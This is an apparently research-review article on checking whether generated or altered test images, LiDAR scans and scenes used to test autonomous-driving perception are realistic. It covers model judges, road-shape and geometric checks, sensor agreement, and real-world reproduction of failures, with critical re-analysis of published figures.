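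Two of the editors came from companies that also supplied a judge. Compared with the other two judges, the Gemini judge accepted 24 percentage points fewer of its own company's edits, 35 fewer of OpenAI's, 37 fewer of Flux's and 15 fewer of Qwen's. These differences show neither favouritism nor self-criticism, although Ruck and colleagues describe the Gemini judge as self-critical because it accepted 65% of the Gemini editor's rain images, compared with 86.7% for the whole jury. Removing same-company pairs did not change the ranking of the editors, and Qwen, which came first, had no judge from its own company.

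Language models used as judges have other well-documented biases. Ruck and colleagues cite evidence that they crowd their scores around a few values and favour round numbers, longer answers and answers in certain positions. In one study they cite, irrelevant features reversed about 35% of preferences between two answers but changed only 9% of scores given to single answers. Ruck and colleagues therefore asked for a yes or no on each edit instead of a score or a choice between two edits. This format avoids some of these biases, but a judge can still be too lenient or too strict.

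The study's largest gap is that no person rated the images. To justify relying on models, the researchers cite a survey in which model scores correlated with human ratings of edited images at about 0.72 to 0.94. They acknowledge that those were general edits and that the result may not carry over to weather on roads. The researchers work for Advai, a London firm that tests AI systems and could benefit if automatic judging became accepted.

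Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) report a second set of acceptance rates in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*. They tested two small open models on 200 unlabeled images of each kind.

| Images | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Real, from a public driving dataset | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| Real, from the researchers' own recordings | 100% | 100% |
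| Altered with a diffusion model | 79.9% | 84.4% |
| Altered with pixel noise | 52.0% | 28.0% |
| Altered with a pasted patch | 8.5% | 0% |

Both judges ranked the kinds of alteration in the same order, but they often disagreed about individual images. Kappa was between 0.12 and 0.18, except for the kinds on which they almost always agreed. They disagreed on about one in four of the diffusion-altered images. In Ruck and colleagues' study, the three judges split on about 42% of the edited images. Judges like these can help a tester choose a generator, but they are much less reliable for judging the single image behind a reported failure.

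### Can a judge of appearance notice broken physics?

Ruck and colleagues did not ask their judges to check the length of a shadow or the height of a pedestrian, but the judges sometimes detected physical errors. One rejected an albumentations image because the fog covered near and distant objects equally, as it does when a filter ignores distance. This one explanation doesn't show how many such errors the judges missed.

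Several studies have tested this ability directly. In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026), people were right 80% to 87% of the time, depending on the lighting, the distance of the object and the plausibility of the scene. Guessing would be right about 8% of the time. The best model in the results, Llama 3.2 11B, scored between 16% and 31%, and GPT-4o scored between 14% and 24%. Most of the models are small or old, so the evidence doesn't support a claim as broad as the title.

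*PhyDetEx* (2025) found that vision-language models tend to assume a generated video is physically plausible, and that their performance changes substantially with the wording of the prompt. Newer models did better than older ones several times their size, which suggests that results like these go out of date quickly. *TRAVL* (2025) found that models could sometimes beat chance on tests of video plausibility by exploiting patterns in the wording or order of the answers. Its own test pairs 150 real videos with 150 implausible ones, and the researchers rewrote the answer choices until those shortcuts stopped working.

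Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of still images in *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* They rendered 500 simple scenes of boxes, spheres and similar shapes. Each scene had one correct image and ten that each contained a known error, such as a missing shadow, a reflection of the wrong object or an object floating above its support. The models had to classify each image as correct or identify its error.

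Without training, LLaVA-1.5-7B reported an error in almost every image and recognised only 2% of the correct images as correct. This is the opposite of the bias that *PhyDetEx* found, so a tester can't assume that an untried model will err in a particular direction.

Esfahani and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 300 of the scenes and tested it on others. They scored it from 0 to 100 by averaging the F-measure over the eleven possible answers:

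| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| New scenes, errors made as in training | 64.0 |
| New shapes, materials and lighting | 52.4 |
| Errors made by a different method | 40.8 |
| People, on new scenes with errors made as in training | 82.0 |

In the third test, the researchers produced a familiar type of error by a different method. For example, they could make a shadow point in the wrong direction by moving the light or by pasting in a shadow from another rendering, and the model had trained on only one of these. The fall of 23 points suggests that the model had partly learned to recognise traces of the editing method rather than the physical error. A tester who changes generators would face the same problem, as DeepNaqqal's results on unseen generators also suggest.

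Even where the model did well, it would be a wasteful filter. On new scenes with familiar errors, it recognised 99.6% of the faulty images and 85.8% of the correct ones. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 generated images break a physical rule. The model would reject nearly all 100, but also about 128 of the 900 correct images, so more than half of its rejections would be wrong.

These were simple rendered scenes, and the models that Esfahani and colleagues tested have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. A larger model may do better. A tester can find out by planting known errors in real photographs, such as a removed shadow or a pedestrian at twice the right height, and counting how many the judge reports. The test should also include unaltered photographs and more than one way of making each kind of error.

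## Checking scene content, geometry and agreement between sensors

A tester can also check particular facts about a test image, such as whether the road still runs where it did before the edit, or whether a pedestrian's height fits her distance from the camera. When an image fails such a check, the tester knows what is wrong with it. But each check covers only one fact, and many use another neural network to measure it.

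### Comparing the road before and after an edit

A segmentation network labels each pixel of an image as road, car, sky or another class. To check an edit, a tester can run the network on the original and edited images, keep only the pixels labelled as road, and compare the two shapes. Baresi and colleagues make this comparison with a score called OC-TSS (one class, targeted semantic segmentation), which is 1 if the road shapes match exactly and 0 if they are completely different. They reject any image that scores below 0.9.

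The paper gives two examples, both made from a simulator image of a straight road. One edit changed the scenery but left the road straight, and it passed with a score of 0.983. The other bent the road to the left and failed with 0.732. Rejecting it prevented a false failure, because a car that followed the bend in the edited image would have driven off the simulator's straight road.

A threshold of 0.9 could allow errors larger than a pedestrian if OC-TSS behaves like intersection over union, which divides the area two shapes share by the total area they cover together. Two road shapes of equal size would then reach 0.9 if they shared about 95% of their pixels. In the simulator's images of 160 by 320 pixels, a road might cover 15,000 pixels, so nearly 800 of them could be in the wrong place, while a pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 30 tall covers only 300.

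To choose the threshold, the researchers sorted 150 simulator images by hand into straight roads, left turns and right turns. They looked for a value that roads in the same group would usually reach and roads in different groups would not, then inspected a sample of the results. A threshold chosen this way should catch a road that bends the wrong way, but it may be too loose to catch a road edge that has moved by half a metre.

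A lane-keeping system steers by lane markings, but these lie inside the road shape, so an edit can move one without changing the score. An image with a pedestrian smeared into a snowbank beside the road also passes. For tests in city traffic, Baresi and colleagues therefore added pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights, and required a score of at least 0.9 for each. This threshold is strict for small objects, because moving the 10-pixel-wide pedestrian sideways by one pixel lowers her intersection over union to 0.82.

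The segmentation network can also be wrong. Snow that hides the road from a steering model may hide it from this network too, and the check would then reject a good snow image. One editing method repaints everything except the road, which gives a rough idea of how often the network errs in easier conditions, with no snow painted over the road. The check rejected fewer than 1% of these images, and each rejection means that the network either found new road in the repainted scenery or misread the unchanged road.

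### Where the road score came from

OC-TSS began as a way to compare image generators. In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) used two generative adversarial networks, pix2pix and CycleGAN, to make simulator images look more like photographs. They wanted to know which image-quality scores could predict how a vision system would perform on the resulting images.

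One study tested a car detector on 1,064 street photographs and computer-rendered copies of them, and a steering model on 197 matched images from an 11-metre indoor track for a 1/16-scale car. It then compared 13 existing scores with the systems' errors. Images that SSIM, one of these scores, rated as closer to the real ones tended to give smaller steering errors but, with pix2pix, larger detection errors.

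The researchers then trained a segmentation network for each task and compared only the class that mattered most to it, vehicles for the detector and road for the steering model. The resulting score, OC-TSS, correlated with prediction error in the expected direction for both tasks and at all three stages of training they tried for each generator. The correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.57, compared with −0.09 to 0.26 when they included all the relevant classes.

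Even a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the systems' errors, and one of 0.15 accounts for about 2%. The score therefore helps somewhat in choosing a generator, but very little in predicting what a system will do with one image. Lambertenghi and Stocco use OC-TSS as a difference, so lower is better, whereas Baresi and colleagues use it as a similarity.

### What the 3% error rate counts

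Baresi and colleagues redrew simulator images in three ways. Instruction-editing changes the whole picture following a command such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting repaints everything outside the road, whose exact outline the simulator supplies. Inpainting with refinement does the same, then adds noise to the repainted picture and redraws all of it, using the edges in the original as a guide, so that the road blends into its new surroundings.

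They report that between 52% and 99% of the images were valid, depending on the method, but "valid" here means only that an image passed the road check. The 99% for inpainting is to be expected, because that method cannot alter the road.

To see how often the check was right, they showed people 108 pairs of original and edited images and asked whether the road had the same shape and direction. The check had accepted half of the pairs and rejected the other half. At least two thirds of the participants had to agree on a pair for it to count, which left 87:

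| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepted the edit | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejected the edit | 16 | 20 |

The paper's abstract gives an error rate "as low as 3%", which counts the 3 wrongly accepted pairs as a share of all 87 pairs. A tester would usually want to know what share of the accepted images are bad, which is 3 of 51, or 6%. The check accepted 3 of the 23 edits that had changed the road (13%) and rejected 16 of the 64 that had not (25%). These figures leave out the 21 pairs on which people disagreed, which are probably the hardest.

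Wrongly rejecting an image does little harm here, because the program can generate another one. It would do more harm if the check kept rejecting the same kind of scene, such as a road half hidden by dust, because the driving systems would then never be tested on it.

### Most failures came from the least realistic images

The researchers tested four lane-keeping systems in nine conditions, such as summer, desert and night, with each of the three editing methods. These 108 simulations produced 600 failures, counting both collisions and departures from the road:

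| Editing method | Images accepted by the road check | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-editing | about 52% | 411 |
| Inpainting | more than 99% | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | about 88% | 92 |

Instruction-editing caused more than two thirds of the failures, and people had rated its images the least realistic of the three. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that these images may mislead the driving systems despite passing the road check. They add that the images were further from the training data, so the systems may just have faced harder conditions. The road check can't distinguish between these explanations, because an editor can cover a road in an impossible texture without moving its edges.

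The twentyfold increase over the simulator's own conditions compares total failures, 600 against 31, rather than failures per simulation. People judged images from the diffusion models, but the simulations used the faster network trained to imitate those models, so the driving systems never received the images that people had judged.

Baresi and colleagues left snow and rain out of the tests because a slippery road may call for different steering and their method doesn't model friction. They kept "winter", though, and an image editor given that prompt may well add snow to a road that still has the friction of dry asphalt. Comparing road shapes would not reveal this mismatch, because the image doesn't show friction.

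### Heights, lines and shadows

Some geometric checks need only a ruler. With a level camera on a flat road, an object's height in pixels is $fH/d$, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $H$ the object's real height and $d$ its distance. Its lowest point appears $fh/d$ pixels below the horizon, where $h$ is the height of the camera. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\text{height in pixels}}{\text{pixels from base to horizon}} = \frac{H}{h}$$

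The ratio of an object's height in the image to the distance between its base and the horizon doesn't depend on the object's distance from the camera or the focal length, so the tester doesn't need to know either. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, a person 1.7 metres tall should have a ratio of 1.13 wherever she stands. For a car 1.5 metres tall the ratio is 1, so its roof should touch the horizon at any distance. This check would catch many of the undersized cars that Woodlief and colleagues pasted into street scenes. It fails on hills, and it can't distinguish a child from an adult drawn too small.

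Lines that are parallel in the world must converge on one vanishing point in the picture. Suppose a row of windowsills runs parallel to a straight road, 6 metres to the left of the camera and 3 metres above it. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the sill 10 metres ahead appears 600 pixels left of the road's vanishing point and 300 above it. The sill 30 metres ahead should be 200 pixels left and 100 above. If the generator puts that second sill 140 pixels above instead, a line through the two sills passes 60 pixels above the vanishing point.

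Shadows follow a similar rule. In a sunlit photograph, a line from the tip of a shadow through the top of the object that casts it points to the sun's position in the picture, even if the sun is outside the frame. If the sun is behind the camera, the lines meet below the horizon. A pasted pedestrian has the wrong shadow if its line misses the point where the others meet. This check doesn't work under an overcast sky.

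Drawing these lines by hand takes too long for thousands of images. In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) trained three classifiers to tell generated images from real photographs using only geometric information, without the pixels themselves. One receives the outlines of objects and their shadows, another the straight lines in the image, and the third a map of how each part of the image is oriented towards the horizon and vanishing points.

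To make the test harder, the researchers first trained an ordinary pixel-based classifier and set aside the images that were hard for it to classify. They report each result as an AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen generated image as more likely to be generated than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. On outdoor images, mostly street scenes, the pixel-based classifier scored 0.51 and the classifier that used the orientation map scored 0.84. Across all tests, the three classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.97.

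The classifiers often caught different images. On 5,249 difficult outdoor images from the generator Stable Diffusion XL, the line classifier caught 81%, the orientation classifier 85% and the shadow classifier 59%. Together they caught 97%. But a tester who rejects an image whenever any of the three flags it will also reject more real scenes. If each classifier wrongly flagged 15% of real photographs, independently of the others, together they would flag 39%.

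These classifiers learned to separate real images from generated ones, so they can rely on differences other than geometric errors. If a generator favours certain camera angles, for example, a classifier can use that preference even when every shadow is correct. Sarkar and colleagues print heat maps that often highlight real errors, such as two chairs whose shadows imply different lights, but a handful of examples can't show how often this happens overall.

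The classifiers also depend on earlier networks that find the shadows and lines. If the shadow finder misses a faint shadow, the classifier receives an incomplete outline. All three classifiers were trained on images from one generator, Kandinsky, and did well on most others but poorly on DeepFloyd. The generators date from 2023, and newer ones may make fewer of these geometric errors.

Most of the geometry in an edited street photograph is real, so one bad shadow may not change how the whole image is classified. The researchers show the shadow classifier detecting wrongly lit objects in a few composite pictures, though. A tester who knows which object the editor added can do better by checking that object's height and shadow directly.

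### What a laser scanner can record

A spinning LiDAR sends out each beam at a known angle and normally records one distance for it. Zyrianov, Zhu and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Generate Realistic LiDAR Point Clouds*, built a generator called LiDARGen around this fact. It stores a scan as an image whose rows are vertical angles and whose columns are horizontal angles. Each cell holds one distance and the strength of the reflection. A point at position $(x, y, z)$, measured from the scanner, belongs in the cell given by

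$$d = \sqrt{x^2+y^2+z^2}, \qquad \theta = \arccos\frac{z}{d}, \qquad \phi = \operatorname{atan2}(y, x)$$

where $d$ is the distance, $\theta$ the vertical angle and $\phi$ the horizontal one.

A tester can use the same conversion to check an edited scan. Suppose an editor adds a pedestrian 20 metres away, in front of a wall at 35 metres, and leaves the wall's points unchanged. Some cells will contain two points, one on the pedestrian and one on the wall, although the beam should have stopped at the pedestrian. The scanner also could not have recorded a point whose vertical angle falls between two of its beams. The check uses geometry and no trained network, so it goes wrong mainly when the tester has the wrong angles for the scanner. It also needs an exception for scanners that record a second echo on some beams.

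Zyrianov and colleagues claim that their format guarantees physical feasibility. It rules out two surfaces on one beam, but it allows a car with no recognisable shape. *Towards Realistic Scene Generation with LiDAR Diffusion Models* (Ran, 2024) criticises LiDARGen for noisy roads and walls and ambiguous cars.

Real scanners also lose some beams, for example at transparent surfaces, and record a few points where there is nothing. In *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, Manivasagam and colleagues (2023) studied which of these details affect a self-driving system. Using real scans as a guide, they removed points from simulated scans, added echoes and stray points, or corrected the shapes of objects, then followed the effects through the system's perception, prediction and planning. They single out motion blur, how strongly materials reflect, and the accurate shape of other road users as important, and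 a scan could get all three wrong even if it had exactly one point per beam.

Starting from a recorded scan can keep more of these details. *Generating Realistic and Diverse Tests for LiDAR-Based Perception Systems* (Christian, Woodlief and Elbaum, 2023) tests LiDAR software this way. According to *MultiTest*, the method applies predefined changes to the data and looks for failures by comparing the software's output before and after. The unedited part of the scan keeps its real noise and missing points, but the changed part must still obey the rules about angles and hidden surfaces.

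### One car in two sensors

*MultiTest* adds cars to recorded scenes so that the camera and the LiDAR both register them in the same place. It uses a segmentation network to find the road in the LiDAR data, then picks a position and heading on the road where the new car won't overlap anything already there. It traces each LiDAR beam to the first surface it would hit on the new car, and deletes the background points that the car now hides. It also drops a few points at random and adds a little noise to the rest.

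A renderer then draws the same car from the same position, using the settings of the real camera, and hides the parts of it that are behind nearer objects. A final step adjusts the car's colours to suit the scene. This step changes only the car, so it cannot add a shadow to the road beneath.

To measure agreement, the researchers drew a box around the car's LiDAR points, projected it onto the image, and calculated its intersection over union with the box around the car in the image. They compared five ways of adding cars. The table also gives FID for the images and a similar distance for the LiDAR data. Lower is better for both.

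| Method | Image FID | LiDAR distance | Agreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied cars, random position | 106.13 | 148.24 | 0.31 |
| Copied cars, position on the road | 107.62 | 115.62 | 0.30 |
| Rendered cars, random position | 91.34 | 111.14 | 0.83 |
| Separate camera and LiDAR tools | 65.57 | 133.61 | 0.01 |
| *MultiTest* | 86.89 | 88.87 | 0.82 |

The separate tools had the best FID, yet the car in the picture and the car in the LiDAR data almost never overlapped. FID looks only at the pictures and has no way of noticing this. (The separate tools also added fewer cars. With one car per image, *MultiTest* had an FID of 62.53.)

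The agreement score also misses some errors. Rendered cars in random positions scored 0.83, slightly better than *MultiTest*, although many of those positions were impossible for a car. They scored well because the data from both sensors showed the car in the same place.

Contradictory data caused fewer false failures in this experiment than one might expect. The separate tools lowered the average precision of four 3D detectors by only 3.1 points. *MultiTest* lowered it by 9.0 points when it kept cars without regard to the detectors' errors, and by 22.8 when it searched for cars that caused the most errors. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since *MultiTest* could add up to three cars per scene, and nobody checked the failures it found one by one. *MultiTest* stops counting an existing car only when new ones hide more than 90% of it, so a detector can fail for missing a car that is only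 15% visible.

Editing only the camera image raises the same problem. When Baresi and colleagues moved to the CARLA simulator, they tested a system with three cameras and a LiDAR. They argue that the LiDAR data stay consistent because the road, vehicles and pedestrians stay in place. This holds for the positions of objects, but one of their nine conditions was a dust storm, which appeared in the camera images while the LiDAR measured clear air. The edited scenes led to 25 red-light violations and 3 collisions with vehicles that did not occur in the unedited scenes, and the conflict between the sensors could have caused some of them.

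The task is even harder when cars share sensor data with each other, because each change to a scene has to look right from the position of every vehicle that can see it. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) describes a tool that edits objects in such scenes.

There is less research on LiDAR and radar than on cameras. In their review of the reality gap, Lambertenghi and colleagues count 40 studies that test camera perception, 17 that test LiDAR and 7 that test radar.

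### From one frame to the next

A frame can pass every check described so far and still not fit with the frame before it. Comparing each edited frame with its original limits how far the road can move, but doesn't stop it from jittering between frames. The left edge might be 3 pixels too far out in one frame and 3 pixels too far in on the next, with both frames scoring above 0.9.

A tester who knows how the camera moved can calculate where a stationary object should appear in the next frame. A camera on a car travelling at 15 metres per second, recording 20 frames per second, moves 0.75 metres between frames. If its focal length is 1,000 pixels, a snowbank 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side appears 150 pixels from the centre of the image, and should be 156 pixels from the centre in the next frame. If the snowbank jumps by 40 pixels or changes shape, the generator has redrawn it.

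In a simulator, the distances and the car's movement are known exactly. For recorded video, a network usually has to estimate them, and falling snow may cause errors in its estimates. Snowflakes, wipers and reflections change from frame to frame even in real video, so the tester has to exclude them. The check also can't detect errors that stay constant, such as a pedestrian who is twice the right height in every frame.

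Comparing each frame only with the previous one is also risky. A road edge that drifts by 1 pixel per frame looks steady, but after two seconds at 20 frames per second it is 40 pixels out of place.

Baresi and colleagues say that their faster network makes the frames consistent, but they don't report measuring this. They did measure how abruptly the driving systems steered. Three of the four generally steered more smoothly in the edited scenes than in the originals, and the fourth steered more abruptly as the scenes grew less familiar. Flicker or the unfamiliar scenery could have caused the abrupt steering. *MultiTest* leaves sequences to future work, noting that a test of object tracking would need a believable path for each added car as well as consistent frames.

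*LidarDM* (Zyrianov, Che and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of the problem by first building a 3D scene with moving vehicles, then calculating each LiDAR scan from it. A parked car stays in the same place from scan to scan because every scan comes from the same scene. The scene itself may still be unlike any real street.

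## Reproducing a failure in the physical world

A geometric check can show that a pedestrian is the right height for her distance, but not that the system would miss her on a real street. The most direct test is to build or find a real version of the failing scene, record it with the system's own sensor, and see whether the system fails again. For the snowy road, this would require a snow-covered road, a person or dummy near the kerb, and the same camera at the same height.

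Testers can rarely afford this for every failure, so they often use a cheaper check in which only part of the test is real. The table lists the main options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | What is real | What it leaves unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Matched photographs | Images of similar scenes | Whether the failing scene itself would cause the failure, and how the vehicle would react |
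| Rebuilt scene | The objects, the light and the camera | Anything that depends on movement or on the vehicle's reaction |
| Scaled vehicle | The camera, the motion and the feedback between them | Whether the result holds for a full-size vehicle |
| Altered sensor data fed to a real vehicle | The vehicle, its computers and its motion | Whether a sensor would ever record the altered data |
| Road test | The whole chain from scene to wheels | Other roads, other vehicles and other strengths of the same condition |

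Matched photographs are easy to obtain because they already exist, but they match only in the respects the tester checked. Ul Haq and colleagues, for instance, paired simulated drives with real video that had similar steering, so the scenery could still differ. If a system misses a pedestrian in a generated snow scene and finds one in a real snow photograph, the reason may be that the real pedestrian wore a brighter coat. A large set of photographs helps. If the system misses 40 of 100 generated pedestrians and 5 of 100 real ones in similar snow, the generator is a likely cause of the difference, but the comparison doesn't show which of the 40 failures are false.

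### Rebuilding scenes inside a car

A scene inside a parked car is much easier to rebuild than a snowy road. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) tested systems, including two BMW prototypes, that answer questions about a camera image of a car's interior, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt or which way a baby seat faces.

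ISU-Test describes each scene as a list of features, such as the driver's height, the position of a suitcase and the strength of the light. A renderer turns the list into an image, and the list also supplies the correct answers. The tool then searches for failures by changing features and by combining features from earlier scenes that caused errors. A test fails if the system gets at least one feature wrong. For the lighter BMW prototype, ISU-Flash, 62% of the scenes from this search failed, compared with 30% of randomly generated scenes.

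To test whether these results held in reality, the researchers drew 53 scenes at random from ISU-Flash's failing and passing tests and rebuilt them in a real vehicle. Two men and a woman with suitable heights and weights played the drivers, and a doll played the baby. The phone, drinks can and baby seat were real. The rebuilding took up to six hours, or about seven minutes per scene. Three people who had not worked on the tool compared the real pictures with the synthetic ones and judged by majority vote that every pair showed the same scene.

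The researchers then ran ISU-Flash three times on each rendered and each real image and took its most frequent answer for each of twelve features. In 89% of cases, the answers for the rendered and real images were either both right or both wrong. Agreement was highest on the driver's emotion and gender and on whether there was a phone. It was lower for suitcases half hidden behind the front seats and for black seat belts over black shirts.

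Sorokin and Friedl conclude that failures found in simulation largely transfer to the physical setting, but the 89% agreement rate doesn't measure how often they do. Twelve features in 53 scenes make up to 636 comparisons, about 70 of which disagreed. Suppose that 50 of the 70 were errors on the rendered image alone. If the system also erred on both images in 10 comparisons, 10 of its 60 errors on rendered images would have recurred in the physical setting, or 17%. If it erred on both in 100 comparisons, 100 of 150 would have recurred, or 67%. Agreement would be 89% either way. A tester investigating reported failures needs the recurrence rate, which the paper doesn't give.

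A single feature can also change the result of a whole test. If each feature had an independent 11% chance of disagreement, the answers would agree on all twelve features in only about a quarter of the scenes. The share would be higher if the disagreements clustered in a few difficult scenes.

Some of the disagreement may come from the system's own inconsistency rather than from rendering. When the researchers gave the system identical input repeatedly, its answers were consistent slightly more than 90% of the time. Taking the most frequent of three answers removes much but not all of this variation. Running each real image in two batches of three would have shown how often the most frequent answer changes between batches.

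The study is still a good example for other testers, because it rebuilt passing tests as well as failing ones and had outsiders check how well the rebuilt scenes matched the originals. But it used only one model of car, and the researchers chose feature values partly because people could recreate them. Its images were also single frames from a stationary camera.

### What changes when the vehicle is small

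A model car lets a tester move the camera without endangering anyone, and its steering affects what the camera sees next, as in a full-size car. Before the 2026 experiments, *Mind the Gap!*, by Stocco and colleagues, used this approach to compare a small physical vehicle with its digital twin, a simulated copy. In their review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues list steering and pass-or-fail outcomes among the paper's measures, and cite the paper as evidence that failures found in simulation may only partly transfer to the matching physical platform.

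A failure on the small vehicle may not occur on a full-size one. Suppose a one-tenth-scale car has to stop in a tenth of the distance that a real car needs at 50 kilometres per hour. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so with the same tyre friction the small car has to travel at about 16 kilometres per hour. It then covers the shorter distance in about a third of the time. If both cars have cameras that record 20 frames per second, the small car gets only about a third as many images in which to detect an obstacle. Its failure could therefore come from too few frames, and a tester would have to raise the frame rate to rule this out.

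Only one of the 235 studies in the review investigated whether a small vehicle or robot is a valid substitute for a full-size one.

### Altered sensor data in a real car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco used a full-size Volkswagen Passat in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). They collected 72 ways of altering camera images or LiDAR data, including noise, blur, simulated weather and missing laser points, and tested them at three levels.

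The model-level test altered a recorded drive and measured how much the system's output changed. The hardware-level test replayed recordings on the car's own computers to check whether each alteration ran fast enough. In the vehicle-level test, a program altered the live data between the sensor and the driving software while the car drove itself at 20 kilometres per hour on a public road with parked cars, several bends and no lane markings.

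One of the two systems under test was a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering commands. The other used LiDAR to find obstacles and then planned a path around them.

The hardware tests ruled out some of the most detailed simulations. A camera image has to be ready within 33 milliseconds and a LiDAR scan within 200, or the car falls behind the road. Simulated fog for the camera took 288 milliseconds per image, and one physics-based model of snow took an average of 36 seconds per LiDAR scan. For the LiDAR, the researchers therefore wrote faster approximations. These keep a point at distance $d$ with probability

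$$P(d) = e^{-\alpha d}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the weather, and add stray points near the sensor to imitate reflections from droplets or flakes.

The fast fog may have been too harsh. With it, the system still found an average of 77% of the objects it had found on the recorded drive without fog, compared with 88% and 95% for two physics-based fog models. The settings of the three models may not represent equally thick fog, so this comparison is not conclusive. On the road, the fast fog led to a collision at every strength tested. Although the car and the street were real, those collisions don't establish that the car would hit anything in real fog.

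A test that feeds altered images to a real car still uses synthetic input. It shows how errors build up in the software, whether the planner recovers, and whether the car stays on the road, but it doesn't show that rain, fog or dirt would have produced those images.

The vehicle tests revealed effects that were largely hidden in the recorded data, and the table gives four examples. For the camera, the middle column shows how far the steering wheel angle typically moved from the unaltered prediction (the root mean square difference). For the LiDAR, it shows the average share of original detections that remained.

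| Alteration | On recorded data | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, simulated raindrops | 51 degrees | Completed the route at the highest strength |
| Camera, high-pass filter | 18 degrees | Collided at the highest strength, after 96% of the route |
| LiDAR, randomly thinned points | 74% of detections | Completed the route at the highest strength |
| LiDAR, impulse noise | 96% of detections | Failed at all three strengths |

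The filter, which keeps sharp edges and suppresses smooth areas, looked fairly mild on the recording, yet the car crashed. The raindrops disturbed the steering more but did no visible harm. With the LiDAR system, parked cars disappeared from the detections for a few frames and then returned. Such gaps barely change an average over the whole drive, but a planner may need the missing detections to avoid a collision.

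Across all the alterations, error on the recorded data correlated moderately with failure on the road (rank correlation 0.56 for the camera and 0.40 for the LiDAR), but it poorly predicted which alterations would be most harmful there. None of the five most harmful camera alterations on the recording were among the five most harmful on the road, and only two of the five were for the LiDAR.

Each of these road results comes from a single attempt with one alteration at one strength. A second attempt with the high-pass filter might have succeeded, since the first failed only near the end.

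### Real mud, raindrops and glare

The same researchers also drove the car in real adverse conditions (mud on the windscreen, raindrops, low sun and a wet road) without altering its camera images. They tested the original camera model and a version with extra training on altered images, with three runs per condition. The table shows how many runs each completed.

| Condition | Original model | Model with extra training |
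|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The car's own camera took these images, so they are realisable. The normal runs serve as a control. Of the six normal and muddy runs, only the three muddy ones failed. If mud made no difference, three failures among six runs would all fall on the muddy ones by chance only one time in twenty.

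The original model's raindrop results are the most useful for judging the synthetic tests. The car completed its route with simulated raindrops at their highest strength, but with real ones it failed all three runs, between 35% and 61% of the way along a longer route. The two experiments took place on different days and the amounts of water may have differed, so this isn't a matched comparison. Still, a tester who had relied on the simulated drops would probably have missed the weakness. The glare results were more consistent. The car failed with simulated glare at the three highest strengths and with real glare every time.

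Three runs are too few to show that the extra training solved the problem. A car that fails on half its runs will still complete three in a row one time in eight. If the failure rate were the same in all four adverse conditions, twelve clean runs would still be compatible with a rate as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also trained and tested the model on the same street, although in different seasons and with different parked cars.

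### A stop sign behind a pedestrian

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) made a much smaller comparison with the road. The researchers, who work or have worked at NIST, the United States standards institute, wanted to know whether five object detectors would recognise a stop sign early enough for a car to stop. They calculated the braking distance from speed and tyre friction, much as in the earlier snowy-road example, and added the distance the car covers during its reaction time.

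With a reaction time of one second on dry asphalt (friction coefficient 0.75), a car needs about 6 metres to stop from 10 miles per hour and 20 metres from 25. The car passes the test if the detectors' average confidence reaches 0.75 while there is still room to stop, and stays at least that high.

The researchers ran about 2,000 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, at 30 miles per hour, with different weather and with objects such as ambulances and trees partly hiding the sign. Fog and low light reduced performance the most. They then made two runs with a real car, one at 10 miles per hour and one at 25, with a person standing partly in front of a stop sign. A human driver kept control in both runs.

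In the slower run, the detectors' confidence rose above 0.75 about 28 metres from the sign. At about 10 metres it dropped from 0.85 to 0.15, then recovered just before the stopping distance. In the faster run, confidence was almost zero at the stopping distance and reached 0.75 only about 13 metres from the sign, which would have been too late to stop.

Similar drops and delays occurred in the simulations, and Vassilev and colleagues take this to confirm that the simulations accurately reflect real perception. The two runs show that a partly hidden sign can cause these errors in reality, but they can't support so broad a conclusion. The researchers compared the patterns only by eye and did not test fog or low light on the road. The runs also don't establish that speed caused the difference between them, since the person may have hidden a different part of the sign each time.

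A person was driving, so the detectors' errors had no effect on the car. The runs verified part of the perception system with a real moving camera, but they did not test whether an automated car would have stopped. The researchers acknowledge that the simulated weather is simplified and that the simulated camera lacks the motion blur of a real one at higher speeds.

### When the failure does not recur

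A failure on a synthetic image may be real even if the system succeeds when a tester rebuilds the scene physically. The rebuilt scene may lack the detail that caused the failure, or the system may fail on that scene only some of the time.

Suppose a tester rebuilds 100 failing scenes, 50 with real failures and 50 with false ones. In 10 of the 50 real cases, the rebuilt scene lacks the detail that caused the failure, such as a shadow across a pedestrian's legs, so the system never fails. In the other 40, the detail is present and the system fails half the time. For simplicity, assume the false failures never recur.

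With three runs per scene, a real failure with a good match has a one in eight chance ($0.5^3$) of never appearing, so 5 of the 40 are missed. The 65 failures that do not recur include the 50 false ones and 15 real ones, so about 23% of the failures the tester was about to dismiss are real.

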